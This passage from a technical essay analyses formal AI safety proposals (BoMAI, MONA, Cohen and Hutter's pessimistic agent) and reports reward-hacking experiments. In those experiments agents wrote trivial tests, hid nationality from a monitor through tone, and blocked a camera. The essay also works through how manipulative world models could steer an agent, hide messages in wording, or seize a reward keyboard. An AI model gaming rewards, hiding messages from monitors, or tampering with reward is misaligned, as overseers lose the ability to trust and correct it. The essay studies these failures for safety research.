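A later paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), allows infinitely many states. It describes each state by n numbers and assumes that what is safe in one state is probably safe in similar ones. The agent chooses an action with an ordinary learning algorithm, then looks for a similar state in which the mentor took the same action. If it finds none close enough, it asks the mentor. It also occasionally asks at random, to improve the ordinary algorithm.

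Suppose that n is 1 and the agent is to run for a hundred million steps. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The agent trusts the mentor's earlier choice only within a distance of 0.0001.
2. It asks for help about a million times.
3. It departs from what the mentor would have done about 100 times without asking.
4. Each departure adds at most about 0.0001 to the probability of catastrophe, because the agent is so close to a situation where the mentor took that action. The total is about 1%.
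5. Even if a catastrophe would cost all hundred million steps of reward, the expected loss is about a million, or 1% of the maximum.

The designers choose a smaller distance for a longer run, which lowers the total added probability of catastrophe despite the extra steps. The agent is compared with the mentor starting from the same initial situation, so a disaster the agent causes counts against it even if it acts as well as possible afterward. Plaut and colleagues point out that earlier reward guarantees for agents with mentors, including those by Cohen and Hutter, do not count past errors in this way.

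The number of steps required grows extremely fast with n. In the example, the agent asks for help in 1% of steps, but with ten numbers instead of one, the same formula reaches 1% only after 10⁴⁴ steps. The agent must also see the full situation and measure similarity perfectly, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations that nobody knows how to build. Finally, the agent must know in advance a sufficiently simple class of policies that includes the mentor's.

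These conditions exclude most of what a universal prior is meant to cover. Kosoy's bound becomes infinite when there are infinitely many hypotheses, and the class of all computable policies is too rich for Plaut and colleagues' bound to apply. BoMAI can learn in any computable world, but its guarantee holds only in the limit, with no bound on how long that takes.

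## Long-term planners inside a short-sighted agent's model

Even in the limit, BoMAI is short-sighted only in how it chooses actions, which is by adding up the predicted rewards of the current episode and ignoring everything later. Nothing in its design makes the process that produces those predictions short-sighted. The prior weights a world model by its size and memory use, and Bayes' rule weights it by how well it has predicted the history. Neither weighting includes a term for goals inside the program. A program that simulates reasoners who care about the next thousand years can therefore still be the most probable model, and the agent would then plan its ten steps using forecasts those reasoners chose.

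*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) describes a similar problem in machine learning. A training process searches for a model that does well on some objective, and the model it finds may itself be an optimizer with a different objective.

Limiting an agent's objective to the current episode does not limit the goals of reasoners inside its world model. In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, one commenter worried that the system might hide a code in its answers that would spread copies of it through the outside world. Cohen replied that he saw no connection between this idea and an agent that selects actions for the current episode's reward. He was right about the agent's objective, but reasoners inside its model could have this motive, and they would decide which answer the agent expects to earn the most reward.

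Another commenter asked whether the agent in episode 117 might trade rewards with the agents in episodes 116 and 118, each cooperating because it expects the others to reason the same way. Cohen answered that BoMAI considers only what its actions cause. A participant then imagined the agent giving an answer that leads people to rerun episode 117 many times, with most of the copies ending in high reward. Cohen granted that one could write a world model in which the agent's reward is that of a randomly chosen copy. Here too, the long-term motive would come from the model, not the objective. He thought this model had the same form as the one in which reward is read from the memory cell, since the operator would have to leave the room to start the copies. He added that the model would fail as soon as two copies received different observations.

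### Steering between two good answers

This example simplifies a world model that a commenter described in the same thread. An operator asks for a research proposal, then ends the episode by approving it, for a reward of 1, or rejecting it, for a reward of 0. Proposals A and B each have a 90% chance of approval, so the true expected reward for each is 0.9. But an operator who carries out B afterward will end up building a second, unboxed predictor. The reasoners inside BoMAI's most probable model want that predictor to exist because they hope to influence it too.

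Between episodes, the reasoners work out where each proposal would lead. During the episode, their program predicts 0.89 for A and 0.9 for B. The agent therefore proposes B, and the operator approves it with probability 0.9, as the program predicted. Whatever the operator decides, the manipulative model loses no weight relative to the true one, because its only false prediction was about A, which the agent didn't propose.

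The agent might have proposed B under the true model too, because Cohen and colleagues let it break ties arbitrarily. But the reasoners can make every choice serve a single plan, which arbitrary tie-breaking would not do.

Ties may also be common, because an answer can be a long text. If a proposal has 100 places where either of two wordings would please the operator equally, it has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good versions. The reasoners could choose among them to hide a 100-bit message (about a dozen characters) for somebody who reads the proposal later.

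### Full control from a small share

BoMAI plans a whole episode using only the model with the most weight, even if that weight is small. Suppose a manipulative model has 3% of the weight and no other model has more than 2%. The agent then plans as if the manipulative model were certainly true. It does not choose a model again until the next episode, so if the model's forecast fails at the first of ten steps, the agent still follows the same policy for the other nine.

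In a Bayes mixture, the same model could still break an exact tie, since a 3% share is enough to lower A's predicted reward to 0.8997. But it could not reverse a real difference of more than about 0.03. If A were worth 0.9 and B 0.85, and the other models all predicted this correctly, the manipulative model could at most lower A's predicted reward to 0.873 and raise B's to 0.8545, so the agent would still choose A. If it were BoMAI's most probable model, it would only have to predict 0.84 for A and 0.85 for B to make the agent choose B.

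Planning with a single model also has an advantage, because manipulative models can't combine their posterior weight. Cohen guessed in the thread that a group of them with a tenth or even a fiftieth of the weight could take over the world if the agent planned with a Bayes mixture. To control BoMAI, one manipulative model must have more weight than any other model.

### Which premise excludes the example?

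A benign model's reward must match something in the world that the episode's actions cannot influence through the world outside the box. The number the operator types would qualify, but the manipulative model's reward does not match it, because the model predicts 0.89 for A instead of 0.9.

The model still meets the literal definition, because the trick with heat noise works here too. Its reward matches "the number the operator types, or zero if the answer was A and a certain random event in the room occurred", where the event has a 1 in 90 chance, so the probability of approval for A is 0.9 × 89/90 = 0.89. Everything in this description happens inside the room, so the model counts as benign, and Theorem 5 allows it to guide the agent forever.

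Repairing the definition so that it accepts only natural features would make the model non-benign, and the proof could then exclude it either for being inaccurate or for needing more memory than μ.

The accuracy condition covers the agent's entire future, including the episodes that the mentor runs. If the mentor never proposes A again, the manipulative model is perfectly accurate. The distance between its predictions and the truth is 0.01 if the mentor proposes A once more, about 0.13 if the mentor does so 100 more times, and 1 if the mentor does so infinitely often. In the last case, Hutter's convergence theorem ensures that the model eventually stops being the most probable.

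But the reasoners can avoid this, because even the smallest difference decides a tie. Their program could underrate A by 0.01 at first and halve that amount every time the mentor proposes A. Its future errors then total at most 0.02, and this limit also halves each time. The model eventually meets the accuracy condition for any ε, yet it still rates B above A in every episode. The program needs very little memory, because it can draw the random event between episodes and carry over only the one-bit result.

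The Space Requirements Assumption is therefore the only remaining premise that could exclude the model. It does so if the program is just μ plus a steering rule, because the rule takes up memory. With β = 2⁻¹⁰, storing 100 predetermined choices of wording would take 100 cells and incur a 1,000-bit penalty, unless a short rule could generate the choices.

The assumption fails if a steering model saves more memory than its steering instructions use, for instance by not computing how the operator would respond to unwanted answers. Whether such savings are possible is unknown, so the published proof does not exclude the example. A proof with a repaired definition would exclude it only if the assumption still held under that definition.

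### The limits of steering

One reply is that steering works only among answers of nearly equal reward, which is largely true when the manipulative model has to overrate the answer it favors. Suppose A is worth 0.9 and B only 0.7. If the model predicts 0.9 for A and 0.91 for B, the agent proposes B, and the operator rejects it more often than the model predicted. The model loses an average of about 0.26 bits per episode relative to the true model, so a 10-bit lead lasts about 39 episodes.

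The model could instead underrate A, predicting 0.69 for A and the correct 0.7 for B. It would then lose weight only when the mentor proposes A, by an average of about 0.18 bits each time.

By Theorem 2, the agent's predictions become accurate for whatever the mentor does, so in the long run a model can hide the value of any answers except those the mentor regularly gives. The commenter who proposed the original example concluded that such a model could make BoMAI choose any action at least as good as the mentor's best.

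This can leave the model many proposals to choose from. If the mentor's best proposals are worth 0.6 and the best possible ones 0.95, the model could make every proposal above 0.6 look bad except the one that suits its plans, and the guarantee of human-level reward would still hold. The steering reply is therefore strongest when BoMAI is no better than its mentor, but Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to become vastly better.

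Another reply is that evidence counts more heavily against a model when its steering causes a larger loss. This is true if the steering leads to a result that the model predicted wrongly. But in the tie between A and B, the model predicts the result correctly, so the argument does not apply.

Even when the model predicts wrongly, the penalty for one episode can be small. When it overrates B at 0.91, the penalty for a rejection is only about 1.7 bits.

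### MONA: a short horizon in training

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind have applied a short horizon to the training of neural networks. Their paper *MONA* introduces Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, a form of reinforcement learning designed to prevent multi-step reward hacking. In this kind of hacking, an agent earns high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps working together. They intended the method to work even when the overseer cannot recognize the strategy as bad.

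Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action a, in state s, that maximizes its immediate reward plus all expected later rewards. MONA trains it to maximize only

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only in ways that the overseer expects to work. Farquhar and colleagues prove that it has no incentive to control later states or rewards, although it does have an incentive to manipulate the current approval. BoMAI's operator has a similar role to the overseer, having to reward an answer before seeing where it leads.

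Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same rewards:

- **Writing tests and code.** A Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code, which it had to get past its own tests. Another language model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA agent had a lower measured reward and wrote better code.
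- **Reviewing loans.** The agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. In the artificial data, the correct decision always matched nationality, but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent learned to convey it through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor did not notice. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without using nationality.
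- **Blocking a camera.** In a simple grid world, the agent was supposed to push one of two blocks into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw a block go in. Agents with a long horizon learned to block the camera with one block and collect the reward twice. The MONA agent did not.

In the grid world, the researchers also added random errors to the approval. The agent then needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with large errors, it performed well at some horizons without any hacking.

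The hacking returned when approval depended on outcomes. In a variant of the loan task, a separate model with fixed weights made the decision, which served as the approval for the agent's summary. The agent learned to influence the decision through the tone of the summary, so nationality affected the outcome again. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval must depend on whether a plan looks good in advance, not on how it turns out.

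MONA does not prevent single-step hacks, such as writing code that lists the expected test results. It may also prevent an agent from learning excellent strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's Move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which top players at first took for a blunder. In 2025 they presented MONA as preparation for much more capable systems, and did not recommend it for the systems of the time.

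MONA uses a short-sighted training objective, but the resulting network may not be short-sighted. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA removes the incentive for multi-step hacking but doesn't guarantee that the agent won't do it. A commenter on the forum post *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* repeats an example of how a long-term goal could arise. Designers train an agent to go through blue doors in the current episode, but it comes to care about blue doors in later episodes too. If both goals produce the same behavior during training, the rewards cannot distinguish them.

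If two actions, A and B, get equal approval, MONA's training favors neither, so a network with long-term goals could choose whichever suits those goals. The approval could also steer the agent, because Farquhar and colleagues allow a learned model to provide it. If both actions would otherwise get 0.90, and reasoners inside that model lowered A's approval to 0.89, training would push the agent toward B.

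## The pessimistic agent and unprecedented events

BoMAI plans each episode with a single model, so a manipulative model can control the whole episode with only a narrow lead. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that judges every plan by the least favorable of its leading models. This agent has no sealed room or episodes, and it counts reward over its entire future. It is meant to avoid disasters that its designers cannot define. They could program it to avoid any outcome they listed, but nobody can list every bad outcome in a complex environment.

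### Planning for the worst leading model

The agent values a plan by its expected discounted reward,

(1 − γ) · (r₀ + γ · r₁ + γ² · r₂ + …),

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards from now on, each between 0 and 1, and the discount factor γ is a number below 1. The factor 1 − γ keeps the total between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, the next hundred steps or so make up most of the value.

At each step, the agent does the following:

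1. It ranks all world models by their current weight.
2. It goes down the ranking and collects models until their combined weight exceeds the pessimism level, ρ. These models form the top set.
3. For every policy, it works out the value under each model in the top set and keeps the lowest. This is the policy's pessimistic value.
4. It picks the policy with the highest pessimistic value and takes that policy's next action, unless it defers to the mentor.

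In the following example, three models hold 90% of the weight and two plans are available:

| World model | Weight | Value of routine plan | Value of novel plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.10 |

With ρ at 0.85, the top set contains all three models. The routine plan has a pessimistic value of 0.60 and the novel plan 0.10, so the agent chooses the routine plan. An agent that planned with the Bayes mixture would choose the novel plan, whatever the models with the remaining 10% of the weight predicted. If the designers lowered ρ to 0.75, the third model would drop out of the top set and the pessimistic agent would choose the novel plan too.

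If the agent took the minimum over all models instead of only a top set, it would be paralyzed, because some computable model predicts zero reward for every course of action. Cohen and Hutter mention earlier experiments in which Chris Gaskett found that planning for the very worst case did more harm than good.

### When the agent defers

Pessimism discourages exploration, so this agent also relies on a mentor, who can be a human or a policy already known to be safe. The mentor takes over for one step at a time. To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor's policy at random, each with a probability equal to its current weight. It then compares three numbers:

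- X is the value of acting as the sampled mentor would in the sampled world.
- Y is the pessimistic value of the agent's own best policy.
- Z is random positive noise, for instance a number drawn evenly between 0 and 2.

The agent defers if X > Y + Z. It also defers whenever Y = 0, which Cohen and Hutter call the zero condition.

If X is 0.8 and Y is 0.6, the agent defers when the noise is below 0.2, which has a 10% probability. The noise can be arbitrarily small, so the agent has some chance of deferring whenever the mentor appears to have an advantage. The noise can also exceed 1, the largest possible difference between X and Y, so the agent always has some chance of acting by itself unless the zero condition holds. BoMAI, by contrast, hands over an episode according to how much it expects to learn, regardless of whether the mentor might earn more.

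### Matching the mentor in the limit

Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the limit, the value of the agent's own policy is at least that of the mentor's, and the probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero. Both results hold with probability 1 for any ρ below 1, provided that the true model and the mentor's true policy have positive prior weight. The people running the agent must also keep every actual reward above some small positive number.

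The proofs start from a lemma about the top set. As data accumulate, each model's predictions about the agent's future either converge to the truth or the model loses all its weight. Cohen and Hutter show that the limits of the weights sum to 1, so the weight cannot keep moving to new models further down the ranking. A finite group of models ends up with nearly all the weight, and eventually the top set contains only models from this group. Their predictions about the agent's own behavior all converge to the truth, so even the lowest estimate of the agent's value becomes accurate. The true value is above zero, so the zero condition eventually stops occurring.

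The proof about the mentor's reward is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the mentor's way of acting is better than the agent's by a fixed margin infinitely often. The agent then keeps deferring with at least some fixed probability on those occasions.
2. The mentor's actions teach the top set what happens if the mentor acts for one step and the agent then resumes. The agent prefers its own policy to this combination, so the mentor's advantage must come from later steps.
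3. The same argument applies to two steps of the mentor's policy, then three, and so on, so the advantage must lie further and further in the future.
4. Discounting makes this impossible. With γ at 0.99, everything more than 349 steps away is worth less than 0.03 in total, which is too little to supply a larger margin.

Once the mentor offers no lasting advantage, the amount by which X can exceed Y shrinks to zero. The noise is always positive, so the probability that it is smaller than this amount also goes to zero, as does the probability of deferring.

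In a comment on Cohen's forum post (2020), which has the same title as the paper, Rohin Shah says that the agent defers to the mentor only finitely many times. The theorem shows only that the probability of deferring goes to zero. If the agent deferred independently with probability 1/t at step t, it would defer about 14 times on average in the first million steps and would never stop deferring.

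These results hold in the limit, so they don't rule out the agent falling into a trap along the way. The safety theorem does not have this weakness.

### Respecting precedent

Formally, an event E is a set of histories that each end in an action. The event happens at the moment when an action completes one of these histories. Cohen's forum post gives the example "Everyone is probably about to be dead". The main theorem, Theorem 11, says that with probability at least

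1 − (1 − ρ) / (c_E · w(μ)),

the agent never makes E happen for the first time. Either E never happens or the mentor takes the action that first brings it about. Here w(μ) is the prior weight of the true model, and c_E is a positive constant that depends on the event.

The theorem requires a world model that checks for E at every step, so Cohen and Hutter let the agent consider every model that a program can compute within a chosen limit on time and memory. Each check may take only the total time limit divided by the number of steps so far. If the limit is polynomial time, the theorem covers any event that a program can recognize in polynomial time. The proof also works for any other class of models that contains the checking model described below.

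The proof goes as follows:

1. Let μ_E be a model that agrees with μ until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Let c_E be the ratio of its prior weight to that of μ, or w(μ_E)/w(μ).
2. As long as E has not happened, both models have given the same probability to everything so far. Bayes' rule has therefore left their ratio unchanged, and the current weight of μ_E is c_E times that of μ.
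3. If the current weight of μ_E is greater than 1 − ρ, then μ_E must be in the top set, because all the other models together weigh less than ρ.
4. While μ_E is in the top set, any policy whose next action causes E has a pessimistic value of zero. If some other policy has a positive value, the agent chooses one that does not cause E now. If none has, the zero condition holds and the mentor acts.
5. The agent can therefore cause E for the first time only if the weight of μ falls to (1 − ρ)/c_E or below. It remains to limit the probability of this.

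The last step uses the reciprocal of the true model's weight. When μ is true, the expected next value of 1/w(μ | h) equals its present value. Suppose μ and one rival each have a weight of 1/2, and μ gives a coin an 80% chance of heads while the rival gives it 40%. After heads, the reciprocal is 1.5, and after tails it is 4. The expected value is 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 4 = 2, the same as before the toss.

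A quantity with this property, like the gambler's fortune in the proof of Lemma 4, is called a martingale. By Doob's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches k times its starting value is at most 1/k, so the probability that the weight of μ ever falls to 1/k of its prior value is also at most 1/k. The proof requires the weight to stay above this level for k = c_E · w(μ)/(1 − ρ), and substituting this k gives the theorem's bound. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) later uses the same argument to keep the true theory among a predictor's leading theories at all times.

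The guarantee holds from the agent's first step onward because Doob's inequality limits the chance that the weight is ever too low. BoMAI's benignity theorem applies only once the leading model has become accurate. The pessimistic agent can be badly wrong about the world and still avoid E, because the proof requires only that one particular model stay in the top set.

### How close to 1 the pessimism level must be

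Suppose the true model has a prior weight of 1/2, c_E is 2⁻²⁰, and the designers accept a 1% chance of failure. The bound then requires

1 − ρ = 0.01 × 2⁻²⁰ × 1/2, or about 5 × 10⁻⁹.

The top set must cover all but five billionths of the weight. With this threshold, the weight of μ can fall through bad luck from 1/2 to nearly 1/200 before μ_E could drop out of the set.

The constant c_E measures how much harder it is to describe the world when the description must also check for E. Under a prior based on program length, 20 extra bits of code give a c_E of about 2⁻²⁰, and each further bit halves the permitted 1 − ρ. An event that takes 1,000 bits to describe requires a 1 − ρ of about 5 × 10⁻³⁰⁴.

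The designers do not have to write down E, but they need a lower limit on c_E. One ρ then protects against all sufficiently simple events at once. Cohen and Hutter state the theorem for one event at a time, but in their proof every failure happens because the weight of μ falls too low. With the ρ in the example, there is at least a 99% chance that the weight never falls that low, in which case the agent respects precedent for every event with a c_E of 2⁻²⁰ or more. The remaining risk of at most 1% covers all these events together.

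A weight w(μ) of 1/2 for the true model is generous. If it is 2⁻⁵⁰, 1 − ρ must be about 10⁻²³. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for the first N steps and using the resulting weights as the new prior, which could make w(μ) quite large. As with BoMAI, this helps only against models that mispredict what follows from the mentor's actions.

The same proof shows why such a cautious agent at first leaves nearly everything to its mentor. "Step 1,000 has arrived" is also an event, and no action can avoid it. If the corresponding model is in the top set when the step arrives, every policy has a pessimistic value of zero and the mentor acts. The earliest step numbers all have short descriptions, so with a high enough ρ the mentor acts at all of them. Later, the mentor acts for this reason only at steps with unusually simple numbers, such as powers of ten, and eventually this stops.

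### Causing an event now or later

The theorem concerns the action that completes an event, which may come long after the action that made it inevitable. Suppose the agent starts a leak at step 100 that will make a tank overflow at step 600, whatever anyone does in between. At step 600 every policy has a pessimistic value of zero, so the mentor takes over and formally completes the event, which satisfies the theorem even though the agent started the leak.

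Pessimism gives some protection here too, but discounting weakens it. With γ at 0.99, a plan that leads to the event after 50 steps has a pessimistic value of at most 0.39, because μ_E predicts no reward after the event. If another plan is worth 0.8, the agent will choose it. A plan that leads to the event after 500 steps can still be worth up to 0.99.

Cohen points out in a forum post that one can redefine the event as "the agent takes an action that eventually causes an overflow with probability at least p", which happens as soon as the agent takes the action. The theorem applies to this event if it is simple enough and a model can check for it within the time and memory limits. That check may take far more computation than noticing that a tank has overflowed, because it requires predicting the action's consequences.

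Cohen and Hutter also prove that, with the same probability as in the theorem, an unprecedented event is never a useful means to an end for the agent. Once the event has happened, μ_E predicts zero reward, so no plan can gain pessimistic value from anything afterward. If seizing power is a simple enough event, the agent therefore has no motive to do it for the sake of later reward. The agent may still accept a disaster as a side effect of a plan that earns high reward beforehand.

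Protection against E ends once E has happened, because real rewards stay above zero afterward, which contradicts μ_E's prediction of zero reward. If the mentor presses a red button once, the agent may press it later. The theorem can still cover "somebody presses the button a second time", which is a different event with a slightly longer description.

### Actions the mentor would never take

The theorem applies to the event of taking an action to which the mentor's policy gives zero probability. The mentor cannot cause this event, and by the theorem, the agent probably won't be the first to cause it. So as ρ approaches 1, the probability that the agent ever takes such an action goes to zero. Cohen and Hutter call this corollary "Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do".

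The corollary requires that a program can determine, within the chosen limits, whether the mentor's policy rules out an action. The constant c_E must also account for the length of that program, which could be short if the mentor is itself a simple program. If a human's policy took a million bits to describe, 1 − ρ might have to be around 2^−1,000,000. If the human might press any key by accident, however rarely, every action has a nonzero probability, so the corollary excludes nothing.

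A later paper, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), applies the idea to an agent that maximizes reward while staying close to a model of a trusted person's behavior. If that model is an ordinary Bayesian mixture, the agent can exploit unlikely actions that the model cannot confidently rule out. The paper describes the resulting rule as "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do". A pessimistic model of the person gives the stricter rule "Don't do anything I might never do".

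### The coin-flipping mentor

Cohen and Hutter asked whether the agent becomes indistinguishable from its mentor as ρ approaches 1, and found a counterexample. In it, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin. Heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns 1/2, so the mentor's average reward is 3/4.

In the limit, the agent must do at least as well as its mentor from every step onward, including steps where it has just chosen tails. If it alternated, starting with tails, its value with γ at 0.9 would be only about 0.737, so it must choose heads more often. Cohen and Hutter prove that the long-run share of heads stays above one half for every ρ. The agent does better than its mentor, but anyone who counts heads for long enough can tell the two apart.

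Let E be the moment when an observer becomes 99% sure that the coin is biased toward heads. If the mentor chose every action, E would probably never happen, but with the pessimistic agent it happens with probability 1. If ρ is close enough to 1, Theorem 11 implies that the agent is almost certainly not the first to cause E. So the mentor almost certainly causes it first, though Cohen and Hutter do not spell this out. The agent can bring the count to within one heads of convincing the observer, and the mentor's fair coin can then land heads.

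A mentor who would rarely cause a catastrophe when acting alone might be almost certain to cause it after taking over from the agent. The theorem rules out the catastrophe only if the mentor would never cause it, even in situations the agent has brought about. *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (Cohen, 2023) therefore states the result for a "novel event that a mentor would never cause". *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) lists as an open question whether mentors can meet this standard when they inherit the results of others' earlier actions.

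### Tampering with reward

Pessimism also offers an informal answer to the problem of misplaced reward. Cohen and Hutter imagine an agent whose operators in Oxford type its rewards at a keyboard. In one model, the reward depends on how satisfied the operators are. In another, it is whatever number somebody enters at the keyboard. Both models fit all the data as long as nobody interferes.

Suppose serving the operators is worth 0.8 under both models, while taking over the keyboard is worth 0.99 under the keyboard model and 0.05 under the satisfaction model. An ordinary Bayesian agent might try a takeover just to find out which model is right. If both models are in the pessimistic agent's top set, the takeover has a pessimistic value of at most 0.05, and the agent keeps serving the operators.

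BoMAI needs a memory penalty so that a benign model can have the most weight. The pessimistic agent only needs a benign model to be in its top set, because adding a model can lower a plan's pessimistic value but never raise it. If the satisfaction model has 3% of the weight, any ρ of 0.97 or more includes it. Cohen expects that including it would require much less pessimism than a strong guarantee against human extinction would.

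The argument assumes that a model based on satisfaction exists, has enough weight, and correctly predicts that a takeover would leave the operators dissatisfied. None of this follows from the theorems. If describing human satisfaction takes 40 more bits than describing the keyboard, the satisfaction model might have about a trillionth of the keyboard model's weight, and ρ would have to be correspondingly close to 1.

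Cohen and Hutter call the case for expecting tampering a worrying informal argument and the case for pessimism a reassuring informal one. They say the worrying argument deserves to be taken more seriously, but they "do not claim to have settled this matter". Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) return to the worry in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* and discuss their concerns about several proposed remedies, including risk aversion.

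### The price of caution

The proof applies to good events as well as bad ones. If a cure for a disease would be a simple unprecedented event, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will leave the decisive action to its mentor, just as it would with a disaster. Cohen says in the forum post that he does not know how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident that it is safe. Shah raises the same doubt about any method that avoids catastrophe without reference to human values.

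Cohen and Hutter give an informal reason to expect the agent to outperform people anyway. They ask how often humans miss patterns that are 99% likely to be real given what those humans have observed. They hesitantly answer "very often", and an agent with ρ = 0.99 should be able to exploit such patterns.

But the earlier example requires a 1 − ρ of about 5 × 10⁻⁹, some two million times smaller than the 1% in this argument. The difference matters less for ordinary patterns, because evidence multiplies. If each observation doubles the odds that a pattern is real, about 7 observations establish it with 99% confidence, and about 28 meet the stricter standard. An unprecedented event offers no such evidence. Until the event happens, μ_E fits the data as well as μ does, so the agent remains cautious about novel actions however long it runs. It can learn that a novel action is harmless only if the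 mentor takes it first.

### A simpler successor

Ebtekar and Cohen replace the top set with a change to the range of rewards. Real rewards stay between 0 and 1, but the agent's models may also predict a reward of −L, for some large number L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from a new scheme and a great deal to lose. It plans with the ordinary Bayes mixture and hands control to a mentor whenever the value of its best plan is −1 or less. It also lets mentors act at random times, less and less often, to learn from them.

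Suppose the mixture gives a probability of q to a reward of −L at every step from now on. No plan can then be worth more than 1 − (L + 1) · q, so the agent defers if q is at least 2/(L + 1). Right after a simple event that has never happened before, the universal prior always leaves some probability for models in which everything now goes wrong. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the optimizing part of the agent never triggers an event E before a mentor does, provided that

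L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

where K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes E and C is a constant that does not depend on E. If the exponent is 20, L has to be about a million.

This guarantee holds with certainty, whereas Theorem 11 allows a small probability of failure. It also does not depend on w(μ). In the older proof, one particular model, μ_E, has to stay in the top set. In the mixture, every model that fits the history has a counterpart that turns disastrous after E, and the probabilities of these counterparts add up. L therefore does not need to be larger even if the true model has a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰ or less.

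The weight of the true model does affect how often the agent needs help. The expected number of steps at which the value is too low is at most

L / (1 − γ) · ln(1/w(μ)).

With L at 2²⁰, γ at 0.99 and w(μ) at 2⁻⁵⁰, this is about 3.6 billion steps. Ebtekar and Cohen also give a rate for learning, which the 2020 paper lacks. Over the first T steps, the expected number of steps at which the agent's prospects are noticeably worse than its best mentor's grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3). As with the older agent, the comparison does not count the effects of past mistakes.

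The successor also blocks both harmless and dangerous novelty, and nobody can compute it exactly. An approximation might lose the guarantee even if it defers to the mentor at the right times. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, gives an example where an approximate agent and the ideal one make identical decisions about deferring, but only the approximate one causes a failure. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the agent might build another agent without the same restrictions, which a mentor who then takes over may be unable to stop.

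## Can manipulation only make a pessimistic agent more cautious?

Theorem 11's protection against an unprecedented event E holds as long as the checking model μ_E stays in the top set, whatever the other models in that set predict. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen suggests one could perhaps credit the pessimistic agent with solving the problem of manipulative models, although he and Hutter had not proved a limit on its errors in finite time.

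The argument that manipulation can only make the agent more cautious is that the agent values each plan at the lowest estimate among the models in its top set. Adding a model to that set can lower a plan's value but never raise it. If the set includes the true model, the agent never overrates a plan, even if manipulative models have 99% of the weight. A false promise then has no effect on its plans, and a false warning can only make it hold back or call the mentor.

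The examples and calculations below, which are not from the paper, test this argument by applying Cohen and Hutter's rules to manipulative models.

### False promises and false warnings

Suppose the true model assigns plans A, B and C values of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. The table shows what happens, ignoring the agent's random deferrals, when the top set contains the true model and one manipulative model.

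| Manipulative model's values for A, B, C | Lowest values for A, B, C | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.5, 1.0 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.1 | The agent follows A |
| 0, 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0 | The agent follows B |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | The mentor acts |

In the first row, the manipulative model exaggerates the value of C, but the pessimistic agent's choice doesn't change. An agent that planned with this model alone would have chosen C.

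In the second row, the model gives A a false value of zero, which works as a veto, and the agent switches to B. If the reasoners inside the model want B, they have steered the agent without overstating any plan's value. They could even steer it to C, the worst of the three plans, by vetoing both A and B, because C would then be the only plan with a value above zero.

So the argument is right about each plan's value but wrong about the agent's choice, which depends on how the plans compare.

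Theorem 11 still limits what vetoes can lead the agent to do. If B would cause an unprecedented event and μ_E is in the top set, B also has a value of zero. If a model vetoes A and C, no plan then has a positive value, so the mentor acts.

Pessimism removes the influence of false promises, but it lets even very improbable models veto a plan. In a Bayes mixture, a manipulative model with a millionth of the weight could change a plan's value by at most a millionth. But with 1 − ρ at 5 × 10⁻⁹, as in the earlier example, the same model is certain to be in the top set, where it can reduce A's value from 0.6 to zero.

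Manipulative models with different goals can prevent each other from steering the agent. If one model assigns zero value to every plan except B, and another assigns zero value to every plan except C, the agent values every plan at zero and the mentor acts. Manipulation can steer the agent toward a plan only if every model in the top set assigns that plan a positive value.

### Vetoes that nobody tests

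The best reply to steering by veto is that a model loses weight when somebody tests its false warnings. The deferral rule leads to some of these tests. Suppose the vetoing model has 10% of the weight, the honest models have 90%, and the agent knows that the mentor would follow A. When the agent samples an honest model, the mentor's prospects are worth 0.6 and the agent's own best plan is worth 0.5. If the noise is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, the mentor takes over 5% of the time in those cases, which is a 4.5% chance at each step. After about 22 steps on average, the mentor follows A and receives some reward. The vetoing model had ruled that out, so it loses all its weight.

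A subtler veto lasts longer. To make the agent prefer B, the model only has to assign A a value of 0.49. Suppose that each step of A has a 60% chance of full reward and otherwise earns next to nothing, while the model assigns full reward a 49% chance. The model then loses only about 0.035 bits per test. With ρ at 0.99, its weight has to fall from 10% to about 1% before it can leave the top set, which takes about 95 tests, or some 2,000 steps. With 1 − ρ at 5 × 10⁻⁹, leaving takes about 690 tests, or some 15,000 steps. The extra pessimism that keeps μ_E in the set therefore also makes false vetoes last longer.

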